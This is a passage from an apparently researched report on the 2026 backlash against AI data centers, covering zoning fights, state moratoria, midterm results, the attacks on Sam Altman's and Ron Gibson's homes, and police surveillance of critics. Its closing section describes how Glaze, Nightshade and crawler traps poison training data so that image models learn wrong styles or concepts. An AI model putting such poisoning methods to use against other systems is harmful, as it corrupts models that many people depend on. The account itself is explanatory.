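According to Mickle, the AI industry has played down the backlash as paranoia spread by "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), who object to a development only because it is near them. The industry has also put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to target politicians who question AI.

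"Doomer" fits some of the organizations much better than it fits the people who join them. The Center for AI Safety warns of extinction, and PauseAI wants development to stop. But the Snyders, the Gardners and Grayston started with complaints that would all make sense to someone who thought talk of extinction was nonsense.

The NIMBY label is more justified. The Snyders took up the issue because of where the data center was going, and polls about data centers often ask people about their own area. But a classic NIMBY would be satisfied if the developer moved the project to the next county, whereas Bart Snyder now offers to join forces with anyone who opposes data centers, whatever their party. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, describes land-use fights more generally as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. If that is right, better sites would reduce the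 opposition but not end it.

A third label, "Luddite", is older. Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) reports that David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea". Many of the critics Mickle describes reject the word and say they want regulation, or at least a debate, before AI becomes entrenched. John Cassidy, a writer for The New Yorker, instead defends the original Luddites. Interviewed by Flanders (2026) in *The Data Center Revolt*, he describes them as skilled English textile workers who lost their livelihoods to power looms. He says they tried politics first, and some smashed machines only after the political system had failed to help them. On this account, the Luddites understood the new technology well. This is a reasonable defense of them, but it doesn't answer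 Friedberg's claim that the predicted job losses won't happen.

Some of the critics' claims are weak, too. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, calls local concerns about data centers "some real, some overstated". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, attributes the backlash to both real grievances and conspiracy theories. In the Flanders interview, Faiz Shakir, who managed Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, overreaches when he says that talk of buying or invading Greenland is related to data centers. He offers no evidence beyond a general remark about mining and resources.

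### What Bannon and Sanders agree on

The print edition of the Times ran Mickle's article under the headline "One Thing Unites Bannon and Sanders: Concern About A.I." Steve Bannon is a right-wing populist who once advised Donald Trump, and Sanders is a progressive senator from Vermont.

Their shared complaints are largely about how AI arrived. Bannon complained on a podcast in January that there had been no clarity, transparency or accountability, which he said was making working-class people angry. Sanders told the Times that a technology about to affect everyone in the country had received "minimal, minimal discussion" in Congress. The Snyders' experience is a small example of this, because they heard about the data center only after it was approved. Shakir says many communities have nondisclosure agreements over such projects, though Mickle doesn't report one in Wolcott.

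The other shared concern is who will get the money and power. Mickle found that critics of every kind expected the gains to go to Silicon Valley's richest people while the middle and working classes bore the costs. Brookings reports that lawmakers in both parties are warning about the capital, information and political influence that a handful of companies now hold.

This agreement extends beyond famous politicians to voters. Spotlight PA (2026) cites survey data in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their local area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. On most issues, one would expect the moderates to be closer to the Democrats. Anthony Leiserowitz, director of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, couldn't recall ever seeing a chart with the survey's pattern.

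But Americans are agreeing "for totally different reasons", according to Thomas Kahn, a political scientist at American University quoted in the Arizona Daily Star. Critics on the left mainly want public control and shared proceeds. Sanders has called for a moratorium on data centers. Shakir wants towns that accept them to hold out for stable electricity rates, well-paid teachers and affordable housing. He also wants the government to take shares in data center developers and pay the returns to working-class people as a dividend, and he notes that the Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

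The right's demands are less developed in these accounts. Mickle quotes Bannon's complaints but doesn't mention a policy he wants. Kremer wants regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, objected on Twitter in June 2025 to forcing people to give up private property for AI infrastructure. Her complaint was as much about state power as about technology companies. A conservative with that worry would have little reason to welcome government ownership of data centers.

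Republican critics, unlike Democratic ones, also have to contend with a White House held by their own party. Mickle reports that many critics think Trump is protecting Silicon Valley, and a White House spokesman told the Times that the administration's policy was to sustain American dominance in AI. The administration has made some concessions. Its March policy framework calls on AI services to protect children, and Trump issued a proclamation that technology companies must pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. That could help people worried about their electricity bills, but a company that pays those costs can still lower the water table.

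By August, opposition to data centers was straining the midterm campaign. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan had called for state and federal moratoriums, and that a Republican operative had complained that party groups were raising money from technology companies and leaving candidates to face the backlash alone.

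For now, people who disagree about nearly everything can oppose a particular data center together. A moratorium suits them all because it lets them put off deciding what should happen next. Shakir's better deals would let data centers go ahead on fairer terms, but the Snyders went to court because they didn't want one next door at all.

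## Local fights over data centers, and their effect on laws and elections

The Snyders of Wolcott could take their fight to local government because an American data center usually needs permission from a town or county before construction. Mathur and Sharma (2026), in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, quote Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, who thinks local governments are really the only bodies that can turn a project down. Bolthouse adds that they judge a data center much as they would a Walmart or a housing development.

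### How residents stop a project

The simplest way to stop a data center is to win the zoning vote. If a developer needs the council to rezone farmland and the council refuses, the developer has to drop the project or move it. So many residents have attended zoning meetings that some cities have had to hold them outdoors. But residents often hear about a project late, because many companies ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Tran, officials had discussed a Microsoft data center for more than a year before residents learned of it from released records.

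Once a council has approved a project, neighbors can sue, as the Snyders did. They can do this without majority support, but they need money and a legal fault in the approval.

Residents in some places can also force a referendum. In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, passed two ordinances authorizing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center. Opponents needed only a few hundred signatures to challenge them, and submitted 425 for each ordinance (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The city scheduled both votes for December 1. Rejecting the bonds would make the data center harder to finance but would not forbid it.

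Voters have also removed officials who supported data centers. In Missouri, four council members in Festus lost their seats in 2026 over their support for a $6 billion data center, and two in Independence lost theirs after backing a tax break for another. David Batts of Edgecombe County, North Carolina, told the county commissioners "We will primary you" when they approved a data center near his home. He then beat a four-term incumbent in the March Democratic primary. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, replaced their entire town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data center.

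New officials can't always undo their predecessors' approval of a data center. Removing officials who approved one probably does more to frighten councils that haven't voted yet than to stop the project.

### An $8 billion plan in Janesville

By February 2026, the city council of Janesville, Wisconsin, was considering a proposal from a developer, Viridian Partners, for an 11-building data center campus. The city now owns the proposed site, where General Motors ran an assembly plant from 1919 to 2008. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, puts the project's cost at $8 billion and its power demand at 800 megawatts.

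The site's 800 megawatts could supply about 720,000 homes, based on the rule of thumb in Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, that 50 megawatts can supply more than 45,000. All the data centers operating in the New York–New Jersey market at the end of 2025 totaled 657 megawatts.

Opponents organized as No Janesville Data Center and proposed an initiative that would require voters to approve any project on the site costing more than $450 million. If voters rejected a project, any new plan would need a new referendum. A factory of ordinary size could go ahead without a vote, but Viridian's campus would cost almost 18 times the limit. Wisconsin was one of the ten states that voted on data center measures on November 3. The industry's only win that day was in North Dakota, so if Janesville's initiative was on the ballot, it passed.

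A project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, gives some idea of what a town may give up by rejecting a data center. Meta is building one of the largest AI data centers in the world there. Susan Bourgeois, who runs the state's economic development agency and whose job is to attract investment, estimates that construction workers will earn $1.3 billion and taxes will bring in almost $1 billion over five years. Most of the jobs will end with construction. Since work began, residents have complained of brown water that smells of disinfectant, and many now drink only bottled water.

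Places short of money may still find data centers hard to refuse. The head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce described a rural community that had lost its biggest employer and 70 percent of its tax base, and was now trying to attract a data center. Port Washington, Wisconsin, wrote a special zoning code for data centers, and its mayor said the prospect of no development at all kept him awake. But in April the city's voters approved a measure that requires their consent for tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

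### The national counts

Most national figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs that sells detailed reports on the political risks to data centers. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. It describes this as roughly the scale of all of 2025, when the total was about 48 projects worth about $156 billion. That is a fair description of the projects' value, but not of their number.

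A few giant projects dominate the dollar figures. In the second quarter of 2025, the organization counted 20 projects worth $98 billion, or nearly $5 billion each, compared with an average of about $1.7 billion in early 2026. The counts also combine projects that opponents stopped for good with projects they only delayed, which developers may still build. The value of a blocked project is what the developer planned to spend, so it doesn't measure what the community lost.

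The first quarter was also a peak, at least for a while. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) cites Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures of 45 projects and $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. The two dollar figures may not be comparable, because cancellations are a narrower category than projects blocked or delayed.

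The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) gives the total as 833, in 49 states. Facebook groups are a looser measure, because one person can belong to several and joining takes only a click. One count included 268 groups with 360,000 members, an average of about 1,340 each. Signing a petition takes a little more effort, and Data Center Watch found nearly as many signatures in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole second half of 2025.

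Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that these groups oppose some 1,500 planned data centers. If so, the 75 projects in the first quarter were about 5 percent of the contested projects.

### Electricity bills, water, noise and jobs

The complaint about electricity has the best evidence. Data centers use about 4 percent of the country's electricity but 26 percent of Virginia's. In June 2025, Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for the Mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM Interconnection, concluded that demand from data centers accounted for $9.3 billion, or 70 percent, of the region's price increases over the previous year.

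Tran divides the $9.3 billion among the region's 26 to 28 million households and gets $300 to $400 a year for each. This estimate is too high because shops, offices and factories buy electricity from the same grid and must have paid part of the total. Some analysts point out that the prices reflect PJM's forecasts of supply and demand, which have often been wrong, so the design of the market made the increase larger than electricity use alone would have. Data centers are still partly responsible, since the forecasts rose because of them, but a moratorium wouldn't fix bad forecasting.

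Claims about water are more often exaggerated. National estimates vary widely with the method, and Tran notes that data centers use far less water than agriculture does. But two-thirds of the data centers built or proposed since 2022 are in areas already short of water, where a large new user can significantly affect the supply. Residents of Newton County, Georgia, reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began on a nearby Meta data center. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the construction was to blame.

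Data center noise comes mainly from cooling systems and backup generators. How much it bothers people depends on the equipment and how far away they live, so a national figure couldn't show whether one town's complaint is justified. New York has included noise in an official study of data centers' effects, which may eventually provide better evidence than neighbors' accounts and developers' assurances. Some data centers also run gas turbines on site, which emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants.

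The critics are mostly right about jobs. Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterwards. Georgia's chamber of commerce presents the small workforce as an advantage because it puts no pressure on housing or schools. Tax revenue is the better argument for data centers, but states give much of it away. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers has reached about $1.9 billion, and the research group Good Jobs First projects that the Texas exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion. A data center can benefit a town much more than it benefits the state as a whole.

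A more general argument is that the alarm goes beyond the facts. Tran cites one expert who considers AI's use of resources comparable to that of other large industries and thinks the useful question is what society gets in return. This is a good answer to claims that AI will drain the country's rivers, but most of the opposition is local, and the argument doesn't help a family whose well is next to the construction site.

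### What became of Maine's moratorium

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a data center moratorium, LD 307, but the governor vetoed it and it never took effect. According to the veto letter, the bill would have barred state and local authorities from issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, and had a 13-member council study where such facilities should go (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026).

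Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on April 24. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (Budion, 2026) reports that the House voted 72 to 65 on April 29 to override the veto. An override needed two-thirds, or 92 of the 137 votes. *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban* (Kail) reports that the Senate voted 20 to 11 to keep the veto. Data Center Watch says Maine came "within one House vote" of a statewide ban, which is wrong if it means that one more vote would have been enough.

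### New York's order and New York's bill

New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Governor Kathy Hochul said in May that an outright moratorium wasn't on the table, but the legislature passed one in June. On July 14, Hochul signed an executive order imposing a weaker version. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, the state then had four hyperscale data centers and applications for 39 more.

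| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's executive order | New York's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest data center covered | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | Until November 1, 2027 | Up to one year | One year |
| Also includes | A council to study sites | A study of energy, water and noise | A duty on data centers to produce their own energy, some of it renewable |
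| Position in early December 2026 | Dead | In force | On its way to the governor |

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers Hochul's order to the bill, which suggests the industry can accept the order. The order also covers a small market. Virginia has about 17 times as much data center capacity in operation as New York and New Jersey combined. Still, a plumbers' and pipefitters' union objected that the order would destroy well-paid construction jobs.

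Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2 that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign. Hochul hadn't taken a position in late October, but said that whatever happened, data centers would have to bring their own power or pay extra for it. Her administration also suggests that each data center give its community $1 million in benefits per megawatt it uses, a rate at which Janesville could have asked for $800 million.

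### Texas, and the rush to write rules

The Texas proposals are more surprising because they came from Greg Abbott, a Republican governor allied with President Trump in a state that usually welcomes developers. In June Abbott urged lawmakers to regulate data centers aggressively, but his recommendations could not become law until the legislature met. In July his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called on him to impose a moratorium until then. Hinojosa, who wanted to go further than Abbott, won the governorship in November.

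Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes other states and localities, from Alaska to Florida, that are restricting data centers before any developer has proposed one. By late October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Campbell cites.

### Promises to pay for power

The companies have responded mainly by offering to pay. Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, and Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that signed. They promised to cover the full cost of the new power plants and transmission lines that their data centers need, and to sign long-term energy contracts so that households wouldn't have to pay if a project failed.

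The pledge is not binding. Ronnie Kinoshita, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Mathur and Sharma that the administration's plan has very weak enforcement and amounts to a list of recommendations to Congress. Compliance could also be hard to verify, because a new transmission line often serves both a data center and its neighbors, and someone has to decide how to divide the cost.

Microsoft went further on its own and said it would stop accepting local tax breaks, which addresses one of the stronger complaints about data centers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have promised that by 2030 they will return more fresh water to the environment than they use. A company could keep that promise by restoring a river in another state, so it does little to reassure towns whose wells have run dry.

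### Two rival networks of AI money

The AI industry funded both sides of the midterm fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, the industry's best-funded opponent in the campaign, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, itself an AI company. Neither network was set up to help towns fight data centers.

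*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, but about $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money.

More than a quarter of the AI money went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but Leading the Future's spending helped elect Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

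After that the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". White points out that the wins of crypto and AI super PACs include races that their candidates were always going to win, so the networks' overall win rates are a poor measure of their influence. In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

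### The November results

The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence of what voters thought about data centers, because they dealt with nothing else. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures on November 3, 21 of them in Ohio. Restrictions won in 40 of the 41. Granville, Urbana and Piqua were among the Ohio communities that banned data centers outright, while Sunbury and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 percent of all the votes went against data centers.

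McCauley counted 47 measures for the year by November 13, 46 of them limiting development. The extra six came earlier in the year. Both counts include measures of very different strength. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the source of many of the November figures, includes nonbinding advisory questions as well as megawatt caps and zoning referendums.

A record of 46 to 1 also makes the country look more united than it is. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the November measures on the ballot, and people tend to organize petitions where they expect to win. The share of votes, 77 percent, is more informative than the number of victories, and it is close to the 70 percent of Americans who told Gallup they opposed building AI data centers locally. In Ohio, 71 percent favored a temporary ban in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

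The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Harwood residents rejected an initiative to slow down industrial developments such as data centers. Mandan, another North Dakota town, votes December 15 on whether to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

Candidates who criticized data centers also did very well. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised moratoriums. Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills in Maine, has also called for a pause, so a bill like LD 307 might now survive. Abdul El-Sayed won the Senate race in Michigan, and Sherrod Brown won in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

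It's much harder to say how many of these candidates won because of data centers. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) warns that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. In New York, where Hochul made her moratorium a centerpiece of her campaign, 2 percent of likely voters told Quinnipiac that AI data centers mattered most to their choice for governor, while 22 percent named the economy. Electricity prices connect the two issues, and many of the winning candidates made that connection.

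Democrats campaigned largely on utility bills in 2025 and won two of the five seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. In November they won a third, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. The commission can affect what data centers and households pay for power, so that change may matter more than some better-known races.

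The results could also weaken the alliance between left and right. Before the election, Republicans including Abbott and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, were calling for tighter rules. Now the most prominent winners on the issue are Democrats, so Republicans may become more inclined to defend the industry. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch saw this happen with fracking, a method of extracting gas from underground rock. Many Republicans were angry about fracking at first, and Beauchamp expected other states to copy New York's 2014 ban, but the issue became partisan and only five states have a ban today. Opposition to data centers isn't yet partisan in that way. In Gallup's polling, 63 percent of Republicans opposed having one built in their area.

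## The attacks on Sam Altman's home and an Indianapolis councilman's home

Almost everyone who fought a data center in 2026 used meetings, petitions, lawsuits and votes. The two attacks in April were exceptions, and commentators quickly blamed both on the backlash. They blamed it for the Indianapolis attack before police had arrested anyone, and the man charged in the San Francisco attack has pleaded not guilty.

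### The shots at Ron Gibson's door

Most of the details, including the 13 rounds and the "No Data Centers" note, come from a statement Gibson issued on April 6, the day of the shooting. Mirror Indy reports that his 8-year-old son was at home. The bullets hit a few steps from the table where the boy had been playing with Legos the day before, but neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Police responded at about 9 a.m., some eight hours after the shots, and found the door riddled with bullet holes, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). The FBI is helping with the investigation.

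The timing fits the note, since Gibson had spoken in favor of a data center in his district less than a week earlier, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home*. Many people in the county opposed such projects, but Axios found that this was the first time the opposition had turned violent. Gibson told reporters that night that he still supported the project.

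The note suggests that an opponent of the data center fired the shots, but it doesn't prove this, since someone with a different grudge could have left it to mislead the police. The New Republic reported later in April that there had been no arrests, and it is unclear whether there have been any since. Nobody can yet say what the attacker believed or whether the attacker belonged to any group.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

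About an hour after the fire at Altman's gate, San Francisco police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles from the house. Prosecutors say he tried to break into the building and threatened to burn it down. No one was injured at either place.

Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama traveled to California to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*. Much of what the public knows about his motive comes from prosecutors' description of a document police say he was carrying. Local News Matters reports that it was titled "Your Last Warning" and allegedly called for killing AI chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. It also referred to "our impending extinction". Accounts differ on what he wrote about Altman, though either version would help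 prosecutors show intent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he described a plan to kill Altman, while Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he claimed to have killed him or tried to.

He faces separate federal and California prosecutions. The two federal charges are attempting to damage or destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. Federal law counts an incendiary bomb as a firearm, so the firearm charge may not involve a gun. California brought eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty to all eight on May 5.

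In public, the prosecution and defense have argued mainly about Moreno-Gama's state of mind, which matters because attempted murder requires an intent to kill. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward says Moreno-Gama had no criminal history, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had acute psychosis during the attack.

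A prosecutor told the court that the defendant had planned the attack for weeks, and Matt Cobo of the FBI called it "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Planning an attack doesn't rule out psychosis, and a diagnosis wouldn't by itself show that he did not mean to kill anyone.

The only court finding against Moreno-Gama so far came at a bail hearing in mid-May, when Judge Kenneth Wine ruled that there was clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill. The ruling did not decide whether he was guilty.

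Courthouse News reports that the defense also asked at that hearing whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. The prosecutor called any suggestion of favoritism "offensive and untrue", then complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that the state was not entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

Police also wondered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence that she was involved, since a friend could have made it without knowing about any plan.

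On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion, which lets some defendants in California receive treatment instead of going to trial. Maxwell had reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion, but at the hearing they said they were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It is unclear whether that hearing went ahead or where either prosecution stood in early December.

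On April 12, police arrested two people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but Nolan reported that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. The gunfire shouldn't count as an anti-AI attack unless evidence of that motive emerges. OpenAI's security problems began before April. In November 2025, it told staff at its San Francisco offices to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them.

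### Activists and online commenters

The Altman attack was awkward for organizations that warn of human extinction, because the suspect had apparently written the same warning. Within a week, the groups PauseAI and Stop AI were facing questions about the attack. PauseAI's ordinary work is peaceful, such as the petition its Boise affiliate was running.

After the May 5 hearing, Newsday quoted Ward, the defense lawyer, as saying that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. If that is right, critics of the movement can say that talk of extinction led a vulnerable young man toward violence, while defenders can say that the movement gave him something lawful to do and that he turned to violence only when he became ill. The public evidence doesn't show which account is closer to the truth.

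The belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't by itself justify attacking an executive, because OpenAI would carry on under someone else, its competitors would continue as before, and people asking for regulation would find it harder to get a hearing. But a person who thinks extinction is imminent may not consider this, so organizations that warn of extinction have a particular reason to reject violence clearly.

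Some people online approved of the attacks. The New Republic wrote that the reaction on social media "seemed to revel in" the violence, and mentioned inflamed comments on Instagram. It didn't give the number of such comments or compare it with the number of people who condemned the attacks.

Comments like these are weak evidence of public opinion because commenters are self-selected and one person can write dozens. Platforms tend to promote posts that provoke a reaction, so the most extreme comments may be the easiest to find. Some are jokes, and some may come from other countries or automated accounts. The New Republic added that Stanford's AI Index reinforced the commenters' mood, but the figures it cited were about jobs and the economy. Many people who expect AI to eliminate jobs would be horrified by a firebomb. Measuring how many Americans approve of such attacks would require a poll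 that asks about them directly.

### Who gets the blame

Nolan reports that some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attacks. Their argument is that someone who keeps hearing that a few companies are about to end humanity may eventually decide to stop them by force. The document that police say they found gives this some support, since it allegedly warned of extinction and then called for killing.

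Anyone who holds activists responsible for alarming people has to hold AI executives responsible too, because the executives had been spreading the same warning for years. The week before the attack, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it said was too dangerous to release to the public. Nolan acknowledged that the fear might be justified in that case but added that fear is also good marketing.

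The New Republic called violence wrong and ineffective, but blamed the industry's messaging for it, as it did for the wider backlash. It also criticized the companies' conduct, such as OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill. These criticisms explain public anger better than they explain the attack on Altman's home. Millions of people saw the companies' messages and did nothing violent, and nothing in the published parts of the document suggests that its writer was thinking about liability law.

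Some people in the industry accepted part of the criticism. Nolan quoted Roon, a pseudonymous account that many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, as writing that AI labs were "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust" as they competed. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) argued that better messaging would not be enough. It quoted Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who said that many Americans, based on the past 20 years of technology, are "not convinced they're going to be the winners" from AI.

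None of these explanations accounts for both attacks well. The "doomer" theory explains little about the Indianapolis attack, where the only known message was about data centers. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, public argument about AI may have influenced his choice of target without being the main reason for his violence.

### Anti-AI activism as a security matter

American police and intelligence agencies have started to treat opposition to AI as a possible source of extremism. In May 2026, Wired reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* summarizes the findings. Some of the documents use the category "anti-tech violent extremism", which Wired did not find in any public FBI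 or Homeland Security report on domestic extremism.

The category is broad. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau highlighted the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group that held extreme beliefs about AI and was reportedly linked to several killings. But several fusion centers were watching town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. The New York bureau also warned that upheaval from AI over the next five years could lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and to violent extremism.

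The Intercept (2026) obtained a confidential bulletin from a Philadelphia fusion center, where analysts had read social media posts by AI critics and concluded that the risk of physical violence was growing.

There is a reasonable case for some of this work. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of executives' names and addresses, and police need to be able to warn the people on such a list. Comments can also be useful to threat analysts even if they don't represent public opinion, because one person who means what they write can kill someone.

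But angry comments are a poor way to find that person. If 10,000 people post approval of an attack and one of them later commits another, police who flag all 10,000 will be wrong about 9,999 of them. Attending a budget meeting is even weaker evidence of danger, and people who know police are watching may stop going.

The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes, or who threaten national security. That doesn't explain the attention to town halls, though other agencies may have been responsible for it. As context for the documents, Gizmodo cited a memorandum from President Trump that directs agencies to investigate political violence with a focus on groups linked to "anti-capitalism", among other views. An official could stretch that word to cover people who campaign against large technology companies.

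Calling a movement extremist mostly affects whom agencies watch and what they keep on file, so the label matters even if no one faces a terrorism charge. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, and neither of the federal charges against Moreno-Gama is a terrorism offense.

Objections have come from both left and right. A columnist for The Blaze, a conservative outlet, called it disgraceful for police to silence Americans on behalf of big technology companies, and accused those companies of helping create a pretext for criminalizing speech. The column described a coordinated effort by the FBI, Homeland Security and about 80 fusion centers. That description may be too strong, because fusion centers exist to share information, and similar reports from several of them don't prove that anyone planned a campaign against critics of AI.

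In November, Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, that AI industry groups had spent months lobbying to let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. The groups also want the government to designate the industry as "critical infrastructure", a status that would support more funding and closer cooperation with security agencies. The magazine describes the goal as "spying on dissenters", but companies whose executives have received threats have an ordinary reason to want police help. Whether the critics' fears come true will depend largely on whether the new rules limit sharing to threats of violence or also allow it for people who only object to a data center.

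## Image cloaking and crawler traps, the forerunners of Poison Fountain

Long before April 2026, artists were using software to alter their pictures so that AI models would learn the wrong thing from them, and website owners were using it to build mazes that kept AI companies' crawlers busy with worthless pages. Poison Fountain has something in common with both, since it offers poisoned data to crawlers.

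### Glaze and the copying of artists' styles

Image cloaking means making small changes to a picture that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. The two best-known cloaking tools, Glaze and Nightshade, come from a University of Chicago laboratory led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, Glaze began with an email from an artist named Van Deun, who had come across Fawkes, the laboratory's tool for shielding photographs from facial recognition, and asked whether it could also protect her art.

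She worried about style mimicry. Anyone could take a free image model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on as few as 20 pictures by one artist, and the model could then produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fine-tuning takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Artists could avoid this by taking their work off the internet, but most of them find customers there.

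Glaze chooses a style different from the artist's own and adjusts the picture's pixels so that a model's internal description of it moves toward that style, while the picture looks almost the same to a person. A model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style. University of Chicago Magazine describes a lecture in which Zhao showed an image that a model had produced from cloaked work by Karla Ortiz. Ortiz paints realistic figures in strong contrast, but the model's image was an abstract swirl that looked vaguely like a Van Gogh.

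In early surveys of more than 1,000 artists, 93 percent of those who judged the results considered the protection successful. Even when an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87 percent still did. Shan and colleagues also reported success rates above 85 percent against people who tried to get around the cloak, but other researchers soon disputed that figure.

### How Nightshade teaches a model the wrong link

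Glaze is meant to stop people from copying a particular artist, while Nightshade attacks the underlying model that everyone uses. If the attack works, a user who asks for a picture of a dog gets a picture of a cat.

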